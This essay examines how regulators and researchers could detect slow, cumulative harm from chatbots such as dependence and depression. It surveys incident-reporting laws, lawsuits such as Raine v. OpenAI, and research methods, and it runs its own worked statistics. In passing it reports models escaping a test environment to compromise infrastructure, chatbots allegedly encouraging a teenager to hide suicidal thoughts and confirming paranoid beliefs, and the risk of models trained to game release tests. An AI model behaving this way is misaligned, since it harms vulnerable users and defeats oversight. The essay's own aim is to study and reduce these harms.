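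EU lawmakers did recognise slow harm elsewhere in the Act. *Recital 29*, an introductory passage that explains the ban on manipulative AI, covers significant harm to people, "including harms that may be accumulated over time". It adds that a provider need not have intended the harm. A chatbot that exploited a lonely user's vulnerability for months could therefore fall under the ban. But recitals help courts interpret a law without creating duties, and this one concerns what companies may sell, not what they must report. To enforce the ban, an authority would need evidence that a system had distorted people's behaviour and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention accumulated harm, so the reporting system is unlikely to supply that evidence.

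General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, is the most promising of these texts for catching cumulative harm. It lists risks to public mental health among those developers should consider, and mentions manipulation through "multi-turn interactions". Signatories must report serious harm to mental health within 15 days, even if they only have a reasonable suspicion of a causal link to their model. They must also look for incidents in research papers, news reports and social media posts, and may give approximate dates for the incidents they report.

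But the code requires developers to describe an incident, including its start and end dates, the victim or affected group, the chain of events, and eventually the outputs that led to it. For the 40,000 extra cases of depression, the affected group would be 10 million users and the outputs could be a year of ordinary replies. A developer could write such a report only after a study had found the increase. The deadline also starts only when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that never investigates may never have to report. The code does require monitoring after release, which weakens the incentive not to investigate, but it doesn't require developers to compare users' health with a background rate.

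The OECD has the broadest definition, under which an AI incident can be an "event, circumstance or series of events", as quoted in the Commission's draft guidance. Two hundred conversations that together made someone ill would count. But somebody still has to notice the illness and connect it with the conversations, and a journalist has to write about the case before it can reach the OECD's incident monitor.

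California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has the narrowest definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists three kinds of "critical safety incident": death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* adds deliberate evasion of safeguards, and gives the deadline for reports as 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a catastrophic risk means a single incident likely to cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The words "single incident" exclude the 40,000 cases of depression, however much they cost. That is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but a lack of reports under it shouldn't be taken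 as evidence that chatbots are harmless.

Sudden harms can also fall outside these definitions. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the July incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be. Lawmakers could get reports of incidents like that by widening the definition, but a wider definition would help with a small increase in depression only if someone had already measured the increase.

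### Rules that do not wait for an incident

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by telling companies how to design and run their products, whether or not anyone has been harmed. California did this for companion chatbots with another law, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, so repeated use is part of the definition.

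Under SB 243, the operator of a companion chatbot must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours of continuing use to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue.

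These duties apply before anyone is harmed, but most of them concern a single session. A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every evening spends 730 hours with it in a year and might never receive the three-hour reminder. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. An increase could mean that more users are in danger, that the service has more users, or that its detection has improved. To interpret the number, researchers would need to know at least how many people used the service and for how long.

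China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 went much further than the California law. It required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene when users showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and forbade providers from designing their services to replace social contact or cause addiction.

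A duty to assess dependence addresses the first step at which slow harms go unreported, because the provider has to look at the user's condition without waiting for an event. But a company can't judge whether someone is becoming dependent without analysing months of private conversations, and people who confide in a chatbot may not want the company, or a government with access to its records, to know how they feel. Li and colleagues accept that detecting a pattern can require sensitive history, and argue for limits on what companies collect and how long they keep it. Companies would also need a reliable way to measure dependence, and researchers have not yet agreed on one. The trials of companion chatbots described earlier did not test break reminders, so they don't show whether reminders would reduce dependence.

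### What lawsuits have brought to light

Some alleged cases of cumulative harm have become public without any reporting rule or study. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. According to their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it about his suicidal thoughts. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him to keep those thoughts from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, and that the rate rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

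The Raines' complaint against OpenAI is good evidence that slow harms can come to light. It describes a process lasting months, with a measured trend, in far more detail than an entry in an incident database. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents that it would not include in a voluntary report. Companies also respond to this kind of pressure. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November 2025. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and the other three concerned people who said that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a mental health crisis.

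OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death. In its reply to the court, it argued that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke its terms of use. Even with months of conversations available, the two sides disagree about what would have happened without the chatbot. A court can examine the conversations for replies that no chatbot should give, but it can't tell from them how he would have fared otherwise.

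Lawsuits also reveal only some cases. A claim needs an injury a court can recognise and someone with the strength and money, or a willing lawyer, to pursue it. The Raines found the conversations when they searched their son's phone after he died. If he had spent two years growing more withdrawn, sleeping badly and falling behind at school, his parents might have blamed adolescence, and nobody would have read the conversations or counted the flagged messages.

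Suppose 10,000 people go through a similar process with a chatbot, 10 of them end up in a crisis, and all 10 cases reach court. The public will know a great deal about those 10 people and nothing about the other 9,990. Some of the others may have lost friends, schooling or years of their lives without any single event to report. Others may have recovered, perhaps with the chatbot's help. The lawsuits can't show how common the process is or how often it ends badly. They also can't show that a rise in flagged messages is a sign of harm from the chatbot, because a person whose crisis had nothing to do with AI might also write more of them. To find out, researchers would need to follow users from before any crisis, including those who never have one.

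## Methods that can detect cumulative harm

Researchers can follow users from before any crisis by running trials, observing people in ordinary life or simulating users with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues compare the three methods and recommend combining them, because the strengths of each offset weaknesses in the others. Trials are the best way to isolate a cause, field studies capture how people behave when nobody is directing them, and simulations can explore dangers that would be wrong to test on people.

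### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to act as a particular person, such as a widower who has just moved to a new city. A tester has this model talk to the chatbot for one session, updates the widower's description to reflect what happened, moves the date forward by a week and starts the next session. The tester can run a year of weekly sessions quickly and repeat it many times without risk to anyone.

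A simulation can show how a chatbot behaves towards a person in a certain state, which is x in the earlier state model, s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t)). It can't show f, the effect of that behaviour on the person, because another language model generates the simulated person's reactions. If the simulated widower stops calling his sister after 30 sessions, this may only reflect stories about lonely widowers in the model's training data. Simulations can therefore help a developer find out whether a chatbot with memory becomes more flattering or possessive over many sessions, but not whether people become dependent on it.

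Most current simulators cover only a few sessions, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Over longer periods they tend to produce unrealistic scenarios, and it is hard to keep a simulated person consistent while letting ordinary life change them. If each weekly session has a 2% chance of taking an unrealistic turn that later sessions build on, only about 35% of simulated years will stay realistic throughout (0.98⁵²). Simulated people can also be stereotypes, and they can't reveal a kind of harm that is absent from the training data.

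Researchers could check a simulator by having it repeat a trial with a known result. For example, in a simulation of the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants should tire of the warm chatbots, as the real participants did. The check would be valid only if the model running the simulation had not seen the trial's results during training.

### Trials with repeated exposure

The trials of Llama and ChatGPT give better evidence of what causes people to change, but they lasted only a month. The longest controlled study that Mitchell and colleagues mention lasted 12 weeks, and longer trials tend to lose more participants.

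*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. Losing this many people can hide a harm or even reverse a result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people given a warm chatbot become dependent on it, compared with 50 of 1,000 given a cold one. If 60 of those 100 leave the trial because they prefer another chatbot, and nobody else leaves, researchers will count 40 dependent people out of 940 (4.3%) in the warm group and 50 out of 1,000 (5%) in the cold group, so the warm chatbot will look slightly safer.

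The nine groups in the ChatGPT trial ended up similar in size, with at least 99 people in each, so the version people used probably had little effect on how many left, though it could still have affected who left. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of those who started using the AI reached the final session, which left much less room for bias from dropout.

People in a trial also use chatbots in unnatural ways. The ChatGPT trial assigned some participants a voice and most a topic, and the majority mainly aimed to reach the required five minutes a day. Phang and colleagues expect that this reduced emotional use, which is usually voluntary. A longer trial could assign only the version of the chatbot, let people use it as they liked, and measure outcomes after three, six and twelve months. Researchers could then ask participants to stop using it for a month and measure again, to see which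 changes last.

### Holding back a version or a feature

In a randomised holdback, a company gives an update to most users but keeps a random few on the old version. Suppose a company adds a memory feature to its chatbot but leaves it switched off for 1% of users for a year. If users with the feature are seeing their friends less at the end of the year than users without it, the feature is the likely cause. Unlike paid study participants, these people use the chatbot for their own purposes. If the chatbot has a billion users, the 1% is 10 million people.

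OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update worked in a similar way, but it measured only ratings and usage. To detect cumulative harm, a company would have to keep the groups apart for months and ask people about their lives outside the chatbot. It would also need a large survey. If memory lowers social contact by 0.2 standard deviations, but only among the one user in ten who talks to the chatbot for company, the average effect across all users is 0.02 standard deviations. By the formula for trial size, detecting that effect would require about 39,000 people in each group.

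A holdback compares two versions of a product, so it can't detect a harm that both cause equally. Users whose version lacks the memory feature may also notice and switch to a competitor's chatbot that has it, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

Research that compares a new version with an old one may keep some users on the more dangerous version. After OpenAI's October 2025 model did far better on the emotional reliance test than the August version, keeping anyone on the August version for research would have been hard to justify. Companies can partly avoid this problem by releasing a feature to all users in random order over six months. They can then compare people who have had it for different lengths of time, though those lengths will differ by six months at most.

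Companies can run a holdback without telling anyone. Phang and colleagues, whose team included OpenAI staff, believe users should know about experiments on emotional well-being and opt in to them. A company could ask for volunteers and randomise only those who agree. The comparison would still be fair, but the result might not apply to people who declined.

### Surveys over a year or more

A panel is a group of people who answer the same questions repeatedly, as in the year-long survey of loneliness. Panels can include people who never use AI, which provides the background rate that incident reports lack. They can also track changes that take longer to appear than a trial lasts.

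The ChatGPT trial shows how confusing data can be when people choose how much to use a chatbot. Phang and colleagues calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. People with less social contact at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09), and people who used it more tended to lose social contact (r = −0.217). Yet people who started with less contact tended to gain some (r = −0.069).

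Part of the explanation may be regression to the mean. A person who joins a study during an unusually lonely month will probably feel better later, whatever they do. If a panel recruits people when they first turn to a chatbot for comfort, researchers could credit the chatbot with a recovery that would have happened anyway. They can reduce this error by measuring people's loneliness several times before their chatbot use changes and comparing them with equally lonely people who don't use one. The correlations are also weak. Time spent with ChatGPT accounted for less than 5% of the variation in how much people's social contact changed (0.217²).

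Panels have practical problems too. People forget how much they used a chatbot, and the model behind it may change several times in a year. Researchers could ask participants to donate their chat histories, which would record the amount of use and often the model. But the people willing to share their histories may differ from those with the most to hide.

### Usage logs

Companies already have records of what people say to their chatbots, and they can analyse these without relying on users' memories. Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers, each using a language model to answer a question such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. They ran the classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and got about 36 million labels. No person read the conversations, and the team kept only the labels.

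The team linked the labels to user accounts, so it could follow about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Most rarely or never showed most of the emotional signs, but for a small number, some signs appeared in more than half of their conversations. Among people with at least 14 days of use, the signs mostly stayed level or became less common over time, but they became more common in a small group, the one most relevant to cumulative harm. The team could not tell from the logs whether ChatGPT or something else in their lives was responsible.

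Differences in logs can also reflect which users choose a feature, rather than the feature's effect on them. Most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, those with voice did not clearly show more of these signs. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

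OpenAI also used real conversations to estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and it found such signs in 0.03% of messages. A weekly figure is weak evidence of how attachment develops. Over a year, 0.15% of users would be affected if the same people showed signs every week, and 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if they were different people every week, though each person's attachment might then be brief. The first possibility looks more like dependence, and OpenAI would have to follow individuals to tell the two apart.

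The estimate also depends on how often the detector is wrong. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 1,500 out of every million users are attached and the detector finds 90% of them, it correctly flags 1,350.

| Share of other users flagged by mistake | False alarms per million users | Share of flagged users who are really attached |
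|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 93% |

OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates for its detector, so the true share of users who are emotionally attached to ChatGPT could be well above or below the estimated 0.15%. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.15% of users would produce the same estimate even if nobody were attached. Heavy users are also more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a detector wrongly flags one message in 10,000, someone who sends 10 messages a week has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm that week, while someone who sends 500 has a 4.9% chance. The detector's errors could therefore explain part of an apparent link between heavy use and dependence.

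*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to find those that might weaken a person's control over their own life. The researchers looked for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, and for users who left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential for these harms in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Other software grouped and summarised similar cases, so the researchers could study common patterns without reading anyone's messages.

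The most common severe problem was the potential to distort users' beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Moderate or severe problems of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. About 40% of all conversations concern software, so an overall average understates the rate for someone who mainly asks for personal advice.

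The ratings are rough. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The study also measured potential harm more than actual harm. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Someone who ended a relationship on Claude's advice and regretted it a month later would be counted only if they said so in the same conversation. These figures are therefore probably too low, though classification errors could also have inflated them.

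In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm were rated positively more often than average. So were conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but those in which users had acted and regretted it were rated positively less often than average. This suggests that ratings can help a company find harms that users recognise, but may mislead it about other harms. Potential harm also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, which could reflect changes in Claude, in who left ratings, or in what they were willing to discuss.

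Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation because privacy restrictions kept them from following people across conversations. This is the most serious limit of their method for detecting cumulative harm. Some users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, even asking whether to shower or eat first. Such a conversation suggests that someone is already dependent but does not show how they became so. Phang and colleagues did follow users across conversations by storing labels without the text, but even a label such as "emotionally dependent" is sensitive when it stays attached to an account for months.

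Skumanich and Kim propose avoiding this problem by monitoring patterns across a whole system without tracking individuals. That could work for harms spread across society, but it would miss much of the harm that builds up within a person. If 1% of conversations show signs of dependence every month, those conversations could come from the same few people getting worse, or from a changing group of people who soon recover. A company can't tell which without some way to link each person's conversations.

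### Safety notes that carry over between conversations

OpenAI now links conversations, but only to recognise people who may be in immediate danger. For example, someone might hint on Monday that they want to die, then on Thursday ask a question about medication that would look harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system in which a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note, called a safety summary, about the earlier conversation. ChatGPT can then use the note on Thursday, for example by refusing to give dangerous details. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

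In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to about 70% or from 70% to about 97%. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more because a mistaken note could change how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

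The system covers only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but doesn't mention dependence. Extending the notes to dependence would be difficult because there may be no alarming message to summarise and the relevant history may go back further than the company wants to keep notes. A system that recorded how often someone mentioned their friends over a year might detect growing isolation, but it would also create a detailed record of their private life.

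### From a long trial to a release test

Developers can't wait a year before each release, but they may be able to use what a long trial has already established. The most promising approach has four steps:

1. Researchers choose a behaviour, such as seeking a relationship with the user, and build versions of a chatbot that show it at different strengths.
2. They assign people to these versions at random for months and measure what happens to them. The results form a dose-response curve, which relates the strength of the behaviour to its effect.
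3. When a developer has a new model, testers score its replies for the same behaviour and find the matching strength on the curve.
4. They read the expected effect off the curve.

The slow part happens only once, and scoring a new model then takes hours or days. Kirk and colleagues have already shown how to do much of this, though their trial lasted only a month. They scored one reply from each model to each of 100 prompts and estimated the median 2025 model's strength at 0.28 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.39).

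Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's attachment after a long trial averages 40 points at strength 0, 46 at 0.5 and 42 at 1. Connecting these points with straight lines gives an expected attachment of about 43.4 for a model at 0.28, with its interval of 0.22 to 0.39 translating to 42.6 to 44.7. Making the model warmer should increase attachment at first but eventually reduce it. The real uncertainty is wider than the interval suggests because the curve is also an estimate. Kirk and colleagues tested no strengths between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so they know only roughly where attachment peaks.

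The method works only if the behaviour that testers score causes the effect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer versions were also more sycophantic. In the invented example, warmth, sycophancy or both could account for the six-point rise in attachment between strengths 0 and 0.5. If a new model is equally warm but not sycophantic, the curve still predicts a six-point rise, although the true effect could be anywhere from zero to six. Researchers could separate the two traits with a trial of four chatbots that combine high or low warmth with high or low sycophancy.

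The score also has to match what people experience. A single reply to a test prompt doesn't show how a model behaves after months of conversation, and users can change its behaviour. Kirk and colleagues found that the unsteered Llama model changed its style considerably when simulated users asked it to. Someone who sets up a chatbot as a romantic partner may therefore get a much higher dose than its default replies suggest. Developers might also train a model to do well on the test prompts without changing how it behaves elsewhere, so testers would need to keep some prompts secret.

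Finally, the curve has to apply to new models and new users. Kirk and colleagues measured theirs with paid British adults who used a 2024 model for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday. A 15-year-old who talks to a more capable model for three hours every night may respond differently. Researchers could test the curve by using it to predict the result of a trial of a new model, then running the trial. If the predictions held for several models from different companies, developers could rely on scores for similar models and run new trials only for unusual ones.

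Even a reliable prediction would be useful only if the predicted outcome mattered. In the month-long trial, warmth changed how attached people became but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. A developer could use those results to estimate how attached people would become to a new model, but not whether that attachment would harm them later.

### A heart drug that improved the wrong measure

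Attachment is a possible surrogate marker, an early sign that researchers measure in place of a later outcome. A plausible marker can mislead, as one did in cardiology. Frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* recounts that doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats without good evidence that this saved lives.

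The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. In one part of the trial, 755 heart attack survivors took one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 took a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a medical review, reports that investigators stopped this part early, after following patients for an average of 10 months, because those on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Their risk of death from a disturbed heart rhythm was 3.6 times as high.

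*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but could also cause fatal rhythm problems. Anyone who judged the drugs by the extra beats alone would have called them a success. The extra beats helped predict which patients would die, but suppressing them did not necessarily keep those patients alive.

The same could happen with chatbots. Suppose that people who feel sad when a conversation ends are more likely to lose touch with friends over the next year. A developer makes its chatbot colder, and the sadness becomes less common. But some lonely users then move to a companion app that tells them they need nobody else. The developer's marker has improved, but those users' lives have got worse. To trust the marker, researchers would need to run trials of different versions of the chatbot, measure both the early sadness and the later friendships, and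 find that the versions that reduced the sadness also protected the friendships.

CAST is also a warning about applying results too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then avoided the drug in patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. A finding about companion chatbots and lonely adults may likewise be weak evidence about students who use a chatbot for homework.

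### Objections to studying users

A year-long trial of a chatbot that researchers suspect makes people dependent can be safer than ordinary use, because millions of people already use such chatbots with nobody monitoring them. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a session and report harm, which people used only for technical problems. They also provided information about relationships with AI at the end of the study. Researchers can also study reduced exposure, for example by recruiting volunteers who already use a warm chatbot heavily and offering a cooler version to some of them at random. A long trial should have a rule for stopping early, as CAST did. If researchers exclude vulnerable people to protect them, however, they will learn little about those most at risk.

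Privacy is a stronger objection, particularly to the analysis of logs. People confide in chatbots partly because they believe nobody is watching. Mitchell and colleagues suggest techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random errors to each person's data before it leaves their device. In a simple version, the device flips a coin. On heads, it truthfully reports whether its user shows signs of dependence, and on tails it reports yes or no at random. Nobody can be sure what any one report means, but if p is the true share of people with signs,

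share reporting yes = 0.5p + 0.25

and a company can solve this for p.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. If 0.15% of users show signs of dependence, reports from a million people give an estimate with a margin of error of about 0.17 percentage points, so the company could not tell the true figure from zero. With 100 million people, the margin falls to 0.017 points. The technique therefore works for counting across a very large service, but not for studying small groups. The protection also weakens over time, because someone who collects a newly randomized report from the same device every week can gradually work out the true answer.

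Companies control the data, whichever method researchers use. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, consider this a major obstacle to research. Both large log studies described here had authors who worked for the company whose chatbot they examined, and outsiders can't check the results against the original conversations. Both teams published their classifier instructions, so other researchers can apply them to donated chats. It would be better still if companies let independent researchers run analyses on company servers and agreed beforehand to publish the results.

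False alarms do more damage when a company uses a detector to act on individuals. Researchers who know how often a detector is wrong can correct an estimate for the whole population, but they can't tell which of the flagged people are mistakes. If only 12% of flagged users are really attached, as in the first row of the table, a warning about dependence would be wrong for about seven out of eight recipients. Gently asking flagged users how they are doing might be acceptable at that error rate, but locking them out would not be.

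Many people also value the use that a detector might flag. Someone with a disability may live more independently by relying on a chatbot every day, and Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to an adviser isn't harmful in itself. A company could therefore test its remedy in the same way as the chatbot. It could give reminders to take a break to half of the heavy users who agree to take part, then ask everyone in the study six months later about their friendships, their mood and what they had missed. If the reminders only annoyed people, the company should drop them.
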